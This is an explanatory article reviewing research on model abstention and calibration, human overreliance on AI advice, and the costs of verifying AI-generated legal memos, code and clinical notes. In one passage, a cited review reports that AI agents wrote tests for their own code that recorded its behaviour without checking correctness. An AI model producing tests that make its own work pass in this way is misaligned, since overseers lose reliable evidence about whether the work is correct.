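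When the question stated the penalty, the check raised every model's score at every penalty tested. At L = 1, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. Scores rose slightly even at L = 0, where errors carry no penalty and abstaining has no benefit. There, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the gain shows that a second attempt can help but isn't evidence about abstention.

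Stating the penalty also helped without the check. At L = 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as it gained from the check alone, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 0.07 to 0.14. When Claude was told in the question to guess freely, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so some of the answers it had been withholding were right.

Without the check, all four models scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, even though the question stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by abstaining on everything. The models nearly always abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they remained overconfident.

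Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so ordinary tests are closer to real use in that respect. A model that follows a stated penalty well may still answer with too much or too little caution when none is stated. Their scheme also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1987", which can be more useful than a flat answer or silence.

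An organisation that uses a system for a single purpose can avoid part of this problem by automatically adding a threshold to every question. Whether the system then applies the threshold depends on whether the model can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

### Whether models can tell when they are unsure

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's confidence affects its decision to abstain or is only correlated with it. They converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice with four options and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models. In the first round, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its choice, adjusted to match how often such choices were right. They also asked each model to rate its confidence in words.

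In the second round they added a fifth option for abstaining. The confidence measured in the first round predicted which questions a model would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as those of the other explanations they tested, such as the question's topic. They used these choices to work out each model's implicit threshold, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. This is in effect the t that the model applies when it isn't given one. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

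The third round tested whether Gemma's confidence affects how often it abstains. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over 25 questions on which it was confident, did the same for 25 on which it was not, and took the difference between the two averages. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so that the difference would reflect confidence rather than correctness. When they added this difference to the model's activity on new questions, the model abstained less often, and when they subtracted it, the model abstained more often. In the last round the researchers gave the models explicit thresholds, and the models changed how often they abstained accordingly.

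This is good evidence that some models use something like confidence when they choose whether to answer, but weaker evidence that they use it well. The confidence a model stated in words helped predict when it would abstain, even though it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the adjusted probabilities did. The questions were also multiple-choice, which is easier than producing an answer, and the models are well behind today's best.

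Some models answer even when they carry signs that they shouldn't. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters handle questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as one about a passage that omits the necessary fact. Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every possible token. The researchers took the highest score for a token that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score for one that would begin an abstention.

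This margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time, averaged over models and tests. But the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, a share that ranged from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of the components they examined. Components in the earlier layers made the model more likely to answer, while those in later layers made it less likely to, though often by too little to change the outcome. Strengthening the earlier components tenfold nearly eliminated needless abstentions, but strengthening the later ones even a thousandfold did little to stop unsupported answers. A small additional program that used the activity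 of these components to decide whether to answer was right 12 percentage points more often than the margin was, and it cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

A model can therefore contain information about its uncertainty that has too little influence on what it writes. This is more hopeful than finding no such information, since a separate component may be able to use it. The weak influence also helps explain why an instruction alone may not be enough.

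*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares instructing a model to abstain with using a separate component to filter its answers. The researchers tested Qwen3-14B, an open model. When they told it to answer only above 65% or 85% confidence, it still answered 79% of the trivia questions in the TriviaQA dataset, and 43% of those answers were wrong. They then had the model answer every question and used a filter to decide which answers to show. The filter prompted the same model to judge whether its answer was true and turned the result into a probability.

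The raw probabilities were too high, so answers rated 85% likely to be correct were right less often than that. Used uncorrected, the probabilities let through 71% of the answers, and the average score was below zero. The researchers then corrected the probabilities using 500 other questions. This alone brought the average score above zero without changing the ranking of the answers, so the raw probabilities had already contained useful information about which answers were more likely to be correct.

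A filter trained on 8,000 examples of right and wrong answers did better still, because it ranked answers more accurately. Averaged over the two thresholds, it answered 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for the corrected filter, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%.

The gains carried over only partly to NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions. The trained filter again beat the corrected one on average but scored slightly below zero, so abstaining on everything would have been a little better. Only about 66% of the answers it released at the 85% threshold were right. Some of that shortfall may come from valid answers marked wrong. After the researchers corrected a sample of the marks, the score was too close to zero to tell whether it was positive or negative. An organisation that sets a filter with one kind of question should test it again before using it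 with another.

The same researchers also tried to train the model itself to abstain, using reinforcement learning, but got no consistent improvement. One difficulty they identify is that the algorithm compares several of the model's responses to a question and favours those that score above the average of the others. If every response is an answer, a higher penalty lowers all the scores by the same amount on the scale they used, so the comparison doesn't change. The penalty can affect what the model learns only when at least one response is an abstention. The researchers tested one training method on one model, so other methods may succeed.

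### The cost of abstaining too often

At the 85% threshold, the corrected filter in that study released answers to only two of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Both were right, so its selective risk was zero, but it would have been useful to almost nobody. The trained filter released answers to 21% of the same questions. Of those answers, 11% were wrong, but the trained filter scored higher than the corrected one.

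The loss from withholding an answer that should have been given depends on how far its probability of being right was above the threshold. At L = 3, withholding an answer that is 76% likely to be right loses only 0.04 on average, because 76% is barely above the threshold, while withholding one that is 95% likely to be right loses 0.80. A slightly wrong threshold therefore does little damage, but a filter that fails to identify the best answers does much more.

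Too much boldness can also lower the score much further than too much caution. In the invented example above, the best score at L = 3 is 20, from answering 40 questions with a 75% threshold. A 90% threshold lowers the score to 16, and a 50% threshold lowers it to 8. Abstaining on every question gives a score of 0, so too much caution can lose at most 20 points, whereas answering every question gives a score of −84. This favours the higher threshold when L is uncertain but probably high.

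That argument assumes that an abstention costs the user nothing. In practice the user may have to look elsewhere, wait or go without. (Refusing a request because the answer might help someone do harm raises different questions, since there the system may well know the answer.) If abstaining has a value v, which is negative when it leaves the user worse off and positive when it sends them somewhere better, the rule becomes

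p > (L + v)/(1 + L)

Suppose L = 3 for a question about a medicine. On a ship with no doctor and no connection to land, abstaining may do as much harm as a correct answer does good, so v = −1 and the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. In a hospital where an abstention sends the question to a pharmacist who replies within a minute, v might be 0.6, which raises the threshold to 90%. A model that assigns its answer an 80% probability of being correct should therefore answer on the ship and abstain in the hospital.

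## Why people check less when a system is usually right

Even a well-chosen threshold lets some wrong answers through, so it matters whether the reader notices them. Overreliance means acting on a system's wrong output, or delegating to the system when one should not. Unlike trust, which is a belief, overreliance is a behavior. An editor may trust a system and still look up every date it supplies, and a clerk who distrusts it may copy its answer because there is no time to check.

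Delegating without checking can be sensible. People who multiply two long numbers on a calculator rarely check the result, and they would probably make more mistakes by hand. Underreliance is the mistake of rejecting correct output, or of doing a task yourself when the system does it better. Someone who redoes the multiplication on paper and trusts that answer over the calculator's is underrelying on the calculator.

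### Why rare errors discourage checking

Suppose a user checks 20 answers and would spot any mistake. The chance of finding none is 12% if the system is right 90% of the time, and 82% if it is right 99% of the time. Most users of the more accurate system would therefore find nothing by checking, and might reasonably expect to find nothing in the next 20 answers either.

The wording of an AI system's answers gives people little reason to doubt them. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the researcher Steven Shaw points out that human experts hedge and sometimes admit that they don't know, which prompts the listener to weigh their advice. Advice from an AI system, he says, "carries few markers of doubt".

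*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) models the incentive mathematically. A recruiter has to decide whether a job candidate is good enough. She can follow an algorithm's signal or study the candidate herself. Studying takes an effort C, measured in units of the value of a right decision, and in the model it always leads to the right decision. She therefore studies the candidate only if her chance of being wrong without doing so is greater than C.

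Let C be 0.1. If the signal leaves a 15% chance of error, she studies the candidate and is always right. If a better algorithm cuts that chance to 8%, she follows the signal and is right 92% of the time, so her decisions get worse even though the algorithm has improved. Following the signal is still the better choice for her, because her payoff after subtracting the effort rises from 0.90 to 0.92. Her employer and the candidates she misjudges bear the loss, and they gain nothing from the effort she saves.

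In this model, a useless algorithm and a perfect one both lead to perfect decisions, and errors occur only with algorithms of intermediate quality. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that real effort doesn't guarantee a right decision. How far it falls short matters a great deal.

### How many errors get through

For a system that answers every question, the share of all answers that are wrong and go unnoticed is

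uncaught errors = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − share of errors caught)

For a system that sometimes abstains, the error rate takes the place of (1 − accuracy). The numbers below are illustrative.

| Accuracy | Share of errors caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 3.0% |
| 95% | 70% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 40% | 3.0% |
| 95% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 97% | 0% | 3.0% |
| 99% | 0% | 1.0% |

If users catch 70% of a system's errors, raising its accuracy from 90% to 95% would cut uncaught errors from 3% of outputs to 1.5%. But if users relax and catch only 20%, uncaught errors would rise to 4%. Greater accuracy makes the outcome worse when the share of errors that users miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In this example, that would happen if users missed more than 60% of errors, up from 30%.

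Greater accuracy cannot make the outcome worse once the new system's error rate is no higher than the old rate of uncaught errors. In the example, this happens at 97% accuracy, where even users who catch no errors are no worse off than before. For the same reason, careless users risk little with a better system. If they already miss more than half of the errors, halving the error rate must help them, even if they stop checking.

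Users may also catch a smaller share of errors even if they check as carefully as before, because an improved system may no longer make obvious mistakes but still make subtle ones. The formula also leaves out the errors people add when they "correct" right answers.

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

Dell'Acqua tested the model on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 résumés for a software job and had to pick the candidates whose mathematical ability was above a threshold. The résumés came from an international survey that had measured people's skills, so the right answers were known. Three groups had advice from algorithms that were right more than 99%, about 85% and about 75% of the time, respectively, and a control group had no advice. The recruiters knew how accurate their algorithm was, practised with it on eight résumés, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.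 The main results come from the last 32 résumés.

| Advice | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% algorithm spent about ten seconds less on each résumé than those with the 75% one, but the number of sections they opened in each résumé did not differ reliably. These figures are adjusted for differences between recruiters. The difference in time is good evidence that people put in less time when they know their advice is better.

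The evidence that recruiters with the better algorithm also made worse decisions is much weaker. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", but the one-point difference in accuracy between the two groups could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). Recruiters with the worse algorithm did better only on a second measure, which also counted how confident they were in each decision, and that result was borderline statistically significant. Both groups did at least as well as the recruiters with no advice.

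Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear in a repeat of the experiment, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also notes that the two groups read different descriptions as well as different percentages. One group read that the better algorithm had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". Nobody can tell from the experiment which of these differences mattered.

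Collins's main objection is that the recruiters made the results worse by relying on the algorithm too little. The better algorithm alone was right 85% of the time, but accuracy was only 74% with a recruiter in charge, so the recruiters must have overruled right advice on at least ten résumés in every hundred. Even the group with near-perfect advice rejected it about 15% of the time. In the model, a recruiter who makes an effort is always right, but these recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own.

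Near-perfect advice raised the accuracy of less experienced recruiters by 17 percentage points but that of more experienced recruiters by only 11, apparently because the experienced recruiters preferred their own judgement. With the 75% algorithm, the experienced recruiters were the ones who gained.

### Following wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, on what people do when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In a puzzle of this kind, a pen and a notebook cost €11 together and the notebook costs €10 more than the pen. Many people say that the pen costs €1, but it costs 50 cents.

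Some participants could consult an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it, without telling participants, to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, at random and about equally often, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. People without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% of the puzzles it was set to get right and 32% of those it was set to get wrong.

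Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and those who happened to get more wrong advice were not reliably less confident. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt the system's answer as their own instead of using it to aid their reasoning. People who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed it less often.

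In the second experiment, half of the participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%, but people followed wrong advice about equally often with the limit (72%) and without it (75%). However, those who rejected wrong advice were more likely to replace it with another wrong answer when they were hurried.

Professionals can also do worse with a system than without it. Mollick describes a task with misleading data and a tricky statistical problem, which the Boston Consulting Group designed so that the AI could not reach the right answer. Consultants without AI solved it 84% of the time, but those who used AI solved it 60–70% of the time.

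### Losing the option of "I don't know"

In those experiments, everyone was expected to give an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline to answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. They chose details that online texts rarely mention, and they chose a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got the questions wrong almost every time.

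In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. When the AI's advice appeared on the screen unrequested, the share of "I don't know" answers also fell, from 35% to 1%.

Some people who used the AI must have given up answers they would have got right, as well as guessing wrong where they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. Across the experiments and conditions without pay for accuracy, people were right 27% of the time without the AI and 9% with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, unpaid people with the AI rated theirs at 76 out of 100 but got only 10% of the answers right. Those without it rated theirs at 30 and got 28% right, so their confidence matched their accuracy much more closely.

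This also matters for systems that abstain well. If such a system declines a question and the user then asks a system more willing to answer, the user may get a confident wrong answer instead of no answer.

### What pay and feedback change

If people stop checking because it doesn't seem worth the effort, rewarding accuracy should make them check more. In the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, half of the participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% versus 88%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

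When the assistant was wrong, they still solved only 46% of the puzzles, compared with 64% when they had no assistant. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Feedback after every answer would quickly have shown them that the assistant was often wrong, which users of a real system may not discover for months.

Marcoccia and colleagues tested money without feedback. In three of their experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. With L = 1, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 50%. The payments had these effects on people with access to the AI:

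| Experiment | Right answers without pay | Right answers with pay | "I don't know" without pay | "I don't know" with pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated once | 10% | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| Reminder at every question | 11% | 16% | 2% | 8% |
| Reminder, and advice shown automatically | 7% | 14% | 1% | 7% |

When they had a choice, paid participants also asked for advice less often. In the experiment with reminders, they asked on about 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3. But paid participants without the AI did much better. In the same experiment, they were right 27% of the time and declined to answer 41% of the time, which works out to a loss of about half a cent per question. Those with the AI lost about 6 cents per question, and would have lost nothing if they had said "I don't know" to everything.

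The payments were small, and a doctor or lawyer with a reputation to protect might respond more strongly. Still, the results suggest that warning people to be careful, even with a small payment attached, leaves most of the problem unsolved. Telling people soon afterwards which answers were wrong looks more promising, but this was tested only in combination with payment.

### When deferring is the better choice

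All these chatbot experiments used advice that was wrong far more often than people had reason to expect. Marcoccia and colleagues chose their questions and model to make it so, because following advice that is usually right is sensible and they would have learned little from it. The newer models they tried, including GPT-5.5, failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the same extent when the advice is usually correct.

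Shaw and Nave likewise say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, and their results support this. In their first experiment, people solved an average of about 51% of the puzzles with an assistant that was wrong about half of the time, compared with 46% without it. If people kept behaving the same way, access to the assistant would have raised their accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

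By the same calculation, if the assistant were right 95% of the time, people who behaved as they did in the experiment would solve about 69% of the puzzles. Most of the gap between their 69% and the assistant's 95% would come from people who didn't consult it, so people would miss more right answers through underreliance than through overreliance.

Whether a person should check therefore depends on what the check can achieve. Suppose a reviewer looks at every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time. The reviewer corrects 20% of the errors, which removes one wrong answer per hundred. If the reviewer also spoils more than about one in 95 of the right answers, the review does more harm than good. In general, review raises accuracy only if

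error rate × share of errors corrected > accuracy × share of right answers spoiled

As a system improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change by mistake. A reviewer who made last year's system more accurate may make this year's less accurate, even if they are just as careful as before.

### When human input adds accuracy

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) looked for the best way to divide work between people and a system. Participants could search the web while judging whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, which could not search, gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities against the known answers.

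In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. They were right 73.5% of the time, and following the AI would have given 73.3%, but the gap was much larger at some ratings. When the AI rated a statement at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while following it was no better than tossing a coin. When it rated a statement below about 33% or above about 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it.

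The researchers used these results to design several ways of dividing the work, and tried them on new participants.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, with its probability | 74.9% |

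People improved accuracy only when the system decided the cases it was sure of and left the rest to them. Showing them the AI's probability for those remaining cases made no measurable difference, because an uncertain probability gave them little information. Seeing the probability did help when people had to make every decision, and showing only three levels, like a traffic light, worked just as well.

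The participants checked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true. This did little harm, and their main mistake when the AI was confident was following it too rarely. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to people's overconfidence in what they had found out themselves, not to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that participants in the first stage called definitely false, 29% were true. People can evidently put in less effort and still give their own opinion too much weight, so a drop in checking time does not by itself prove overreliance.

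This division of work depends on good calibration, because the AI's probabilities determine which cases go to people. The HBS AI Institute draws a related lesson from the recruiters. It advises designing a better way of working with the system rather than buying a worse one, for example by marking borderline cases or asking people to think before they see the recommendation.

As systems improve, people need to decide fewer cases. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still pass some statements to people, but far fewer than with GPT-4o, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They projected this from how people behaved with the older model on one task, and the participants were not professional fact-checkers. A specialist who has information the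 system lacks, such as what a patient said that morning, could add much more.

A reviewer can also make a text safer without making it more accurate, for example if they correct a wrong drug dose but misspell a street name.

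## What it costs to check generated text

A review that catches errors may still not be worth doing, because the reviewer's time can cost more than the system saved. For one generated text,

net value = work saved − cost of checking − (uncaught errors × cost of each)

Using the system saves the time it would have taken to write the text by hand, minus the time spent instructing the system. If a person's draft would also have contained errors, only the additional errors in the generated text count against the system.

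### A legal memo

Suppose a lawyer whose time costs $300 an hour, or $5 a minute, needs a research memo that would take her ten hours to write. She spends 30 minutes instructing a system, which then drafts the memo, saving her 570 minutes, or $2,850. The draft cites 25 cases, and on average two of the citations are wrong. Each wrong citation she misses costs $3,000. These figures are invented.

| Check | Minutes per citation | Cost of checking | Errors caught | Cost of uncaught errors | Net value |
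|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | 0% | $6,000 | −$3,150 |
| Quick | 5 | $625 | 50% | $3,000 | −$775 |
| Thorough | 12 | $1,500 | 90% | $600 | +$750 |

The system is worth using only with the thorough check. Subtracting $600 from $2,850 leaves $2,250 to spend on checking, so the lawyer breaks even when checking takes 450 minutes, or 18 minutes per citation. In Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, the lawyer Stephen Embry imagines a similar job, with ten hours of research and 25 citations, and guesses that checking could take eight hours or more. At eight hours, the lawyer in the example would lose $150.

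The thorough check pays for itself only if the errors it catches would have cost more than $1,500, so the draft must contain more than about 0.56 wrong citations on average. If a better system averaged 0.4, the memo would have a net value of $1,650 unchecked and $1,230 checked. But skipping the check would save the lawyer $1,500 of her own time while adding $1,080 to the expected cost of errors, much of which might fall on her client.

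### What makes a text cheap to check

Some answers take far less work to check than to find. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is right. Code comes close to this when good tests exist, since a computer can run them in seconds.

But tests cover only what their author thought of. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on AI in software development, cites an OpenAI audit of 138 programming tasks that one of the best models had not consistently solved. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the task description had serious faults. The review also cites a study in which many of the tests that AI agents wrote for their own code recorded what the code did without checking whether it was right.

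Checking a summary for false statements is easy if the source is beside it, because the reader can compare each sentence with the relevant passage. Checking for omissions is harder. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that finding an omission means recognising what is absent. Someone who hasn't read the source may have to read all of it, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

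Checking an argument can take as much work as writing it. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026), a reader of a scientific paper must find the main claims and the evidence for each, work out the unstated assumptions, and judge whether the evidence supports the claims. A careful author had this structure in mind, but much of it is not explicit in the prose, so every reader has to rebuild it. Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint", a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. This would take the author extra time once and save time for each reader. Ma has built a prototype, but the idea depends on authors being willing to do the extra work.

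One document can contain some text that is quick to check and some that is slow. A lawyer can compare a quotation with the original judgment in a minute or two, but may need an hour to decide whether the judgment supports the argument built on it.

### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that checking often cancels out what lawyers gain from AI. The argument has five steps:

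1. Language models reproduce patterns in text and have no built-in link to the facts.
2. Their workings are hidden, so a lawyer cannot judge an answer by how the model reached it.
3. Lawyers have overriding duties of honesty and accuracy to courts and clients.
4. Lawyers must therefore check everything a model produces, by hand and exhaustively.
5. As AI makes legal work more efficient, the need for checking grows correspondingly, so the net value is often negligible.

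The lack of a link to the facts is a problem even in specialised products. Yuvaraj's commentary *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) cites a study in which tools made for law firms gave false or inaccurate information 17% to 33% of the time. A system's hidden workings matter less when its output can be checked against an independent source. For example, a lawyer can compare a quotation with the judgment without knowing how the system found it.

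The duty of accuracy also applies to work by people. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply, points out that lawyers already check memos by junior colleagues, so some of the checking is not extra work. It adds that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing, and that Yuvaraj doesn't measure the time involved. In a comment on the article, a lawyer with more than thirty years in practice objects that legal research with AI creates a new burden. A lawyer may spend a long time looking for an invented case before concluding that it doesn't exist, whereas citations in a textbook refer to real cases.

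*From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's guidance on generative AI, lets lawyers check generated text less thoroughly when earlier tests give them a "reasonable basis for relying on" the results. Few lawyers can run such tests, and those who can't must either check everything or accept the risk. A good test result on one task may not carry over to another, and a model's performance can change even if its name stays the same.

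The last step is the weakest. Yuvaraj presents it as a hypothesis, reasoning that mistakes do more harm as people trust AI more. That is a reason to check more carefully, but the extra time spent checking need not equal the time saved. If the lawyer in the example could instruct the system in five minutes instead of 30, she would save another $125 and still have the same 25 citations to check. The paradox therefore holds for tasks where checking takes nearly as long as the work itself. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which are easy to check, from core legal work, which is not.

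Automatic checks can reduce the work of checking, though so far only partly. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested whether AI systems could find false citations planted in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. The best system had an F1 score of 68.8%. F1 is a kind of average of the share of flagged citations that were really false and the share of false citations that were flagged. The systems did worst on citations that misrepresented what a case said, which are also the errors most likely to affect a judgment.

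*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes translating legal arguments into a formal language so that a program could check each step by fixed rules and block any argument that failed. The idea comes from mathematics, where a proof checker can reject a bad proof no matter what produced it. But *Closing the Loop* also acknowledges that legal questions, unlike most mathematical ones, often have several defensible answers.

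### What a spot check tells the reviewer

A reviewer who can't check everything may check a sample. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how much confidence this justifies. In their model, a text contains n claims. The reviewer picks b of them at random and passes the text if all of those are true. A reliable text has no false claims and always passes. An unreliable one has f false claims and passes only if the sample misses them all, which happens with probability

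q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If p is the probability, before the check, that the text is reliable, Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

P(reliable | pass) = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose a reviewer checks five claims in each of 200 texts, and each text contains ten claims. Half the texts are reliable, and the others contain two false claims each. All 100 reliable texts pass, and so do about 22 of the unreliable ones, so 82% of the texts that pass are reliable. If each text contains 80 claims, and the numbers of false claims and checks stay the same, about 88 of the unreliable texts pass. Only 53% of the texts that pass are then reliable, compared with 50% before the check.

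| Claims in the text | Unreliable texts that pass, with 2 false claims | Reliable after a pass, if unreliable texts have 2 false claims | Reliable after a pass, if a fifth of claims in unreliable texts are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 82% |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 78% |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 77% |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 76% |

The last column shows why sparse errors are hard to catch. When a fifth of the claims are false, five checks will probably find one of them even in a long text. With two false claims among 80, the same five checks cover only 6% of the text and usually miss both. Longer texts also pass more often overall (94% of the 80-claim texts, compared with 61% of the ten-claim ones), so a manager who watched only the pass rate might think quality had improved.

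To be at least 80% sure that a text that passes is reliable, the reviewer must check five claims out of ten but 40 out of 80. For 90%, the numbers are seven and 53. When errors are few, the number of checks required is roughly

b ≈ (n/f) × ln(1/q)

so for a fixed number of errors, the work grows in proportion to the length of the text. How sure the reviewer needs to be follows from Chow's rule, applied to the whole text. If accepting an unreliable text does three times as much harm as accepting a reliable one does good, the threshold is 75%. Five checks are then enough for the ten-claim text but not for the 20-claim one.

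Bańka and Chudziak also ran simulations with texts assembled from the labelled claims in two fact-checking datasets. The results closely matched the formula, as expected, because the simulated reviewer chose claims at random and never misjudged one. Real reviewers make mistakes, and some false claims matter more than others. A reviewer who knows where a system tends to fail can do better than random sampling.

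The table assumes that half of the texts are reliable whatever their length. If instead each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, a ten-claim text has a 90% chance of containing no errors and an 80-claim text has a 45% chance. Checking five claims in each text and finding them all true raises these chances to 95% and 47%. Confidence in a long text therefore has to come mainly from the system's track record, unless someone checks most of the text.

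### Generation gets cheaper faster than checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of checking the result. The first falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The second falls slowly because it depends on people's time and on how soon mistakes come to light. AI systems can therefore produce a growing amount of work that nobody can afford to check. Companies still have a reason to use this unchecked work, since they keep the gains while others bear part of the losses.

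Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, and AI is taking over those junior tasks. The paper is a theoretical model, so it shows how these effects could arise but doesn't measure how large they are.

Ma applies similar reasoning to science. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept many bad papers out. AI has weakened that barrier without much reducing the work of peer review. In 2025 a large preprint server began requiring computer science survey articles to pass peer review before it would post them, because AI had made them so easy to write. Ma doubts that better models alone will solve the problem, since anyone who profits from quantity can keep using worse ones.

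The gap matters less where checking is quick. Catalini and colleagues observe that generative AI first became popular for uses such as chat, images and short pieces of code, where people could judge the output in seconds.

### Time saved and time spent reviewing

In software, much of the gain from AI tools disappears between writing code and releasing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers using the full range of tools, including autonomous agents, saved 180% more batches of code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still need people, such as review, but they did not measure review time directly, and releases may lag for other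 reasons.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports data from the vendor Faros AI on teams that used AI heavily. These teams merged 98% more proposed code changes, but review time rose by 91%, the average change was more than twice as large, and the number of bugs rose by 9%.

Review queues can grow even when reviewers do more work. GitHub, a site where developers share code, reviews the security warnings that software projects publish. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found that the median wait for a reviewed version rose from 0.4 days for warnings published in January 2026 to 41.4 days for those published in September. In May, GitHub had reviewed more than five times as many warnings as in a usual month. GitHub blamed the delays on a sharp rise in submissions, but the dates alone cannot show how much of that rise was due to AI.

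Developers may still save time overall. In early 2025, the research organisation METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that when it repeated the experiment later that year, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers left out of the experiment the tasks they least wanted to do without AI.

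Clinical notes are easier to check, because the doctor who checks the note took part in the conversation it describes. An AI scribe records the visit and drafts the note. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine doctors seeing patients played by members of the research team. With a scribe, typing fell from 329 seconds per visit to 99, but the time from the end of the conversation to the finished note rose from 155 seconds to 209. Total time fell by about a minute. With so few doctors, neither the rise in finishing time nor the fall in total time was statistically significant.

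Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* that clinicians in 14 emergency departments typed 722 fewer characters in notes drafted by AI but spent about as long editing them as their other notes. That comparison leaves out the main saving, which is the time spent writing a first draft, because the study measured time only after a first draft existed.

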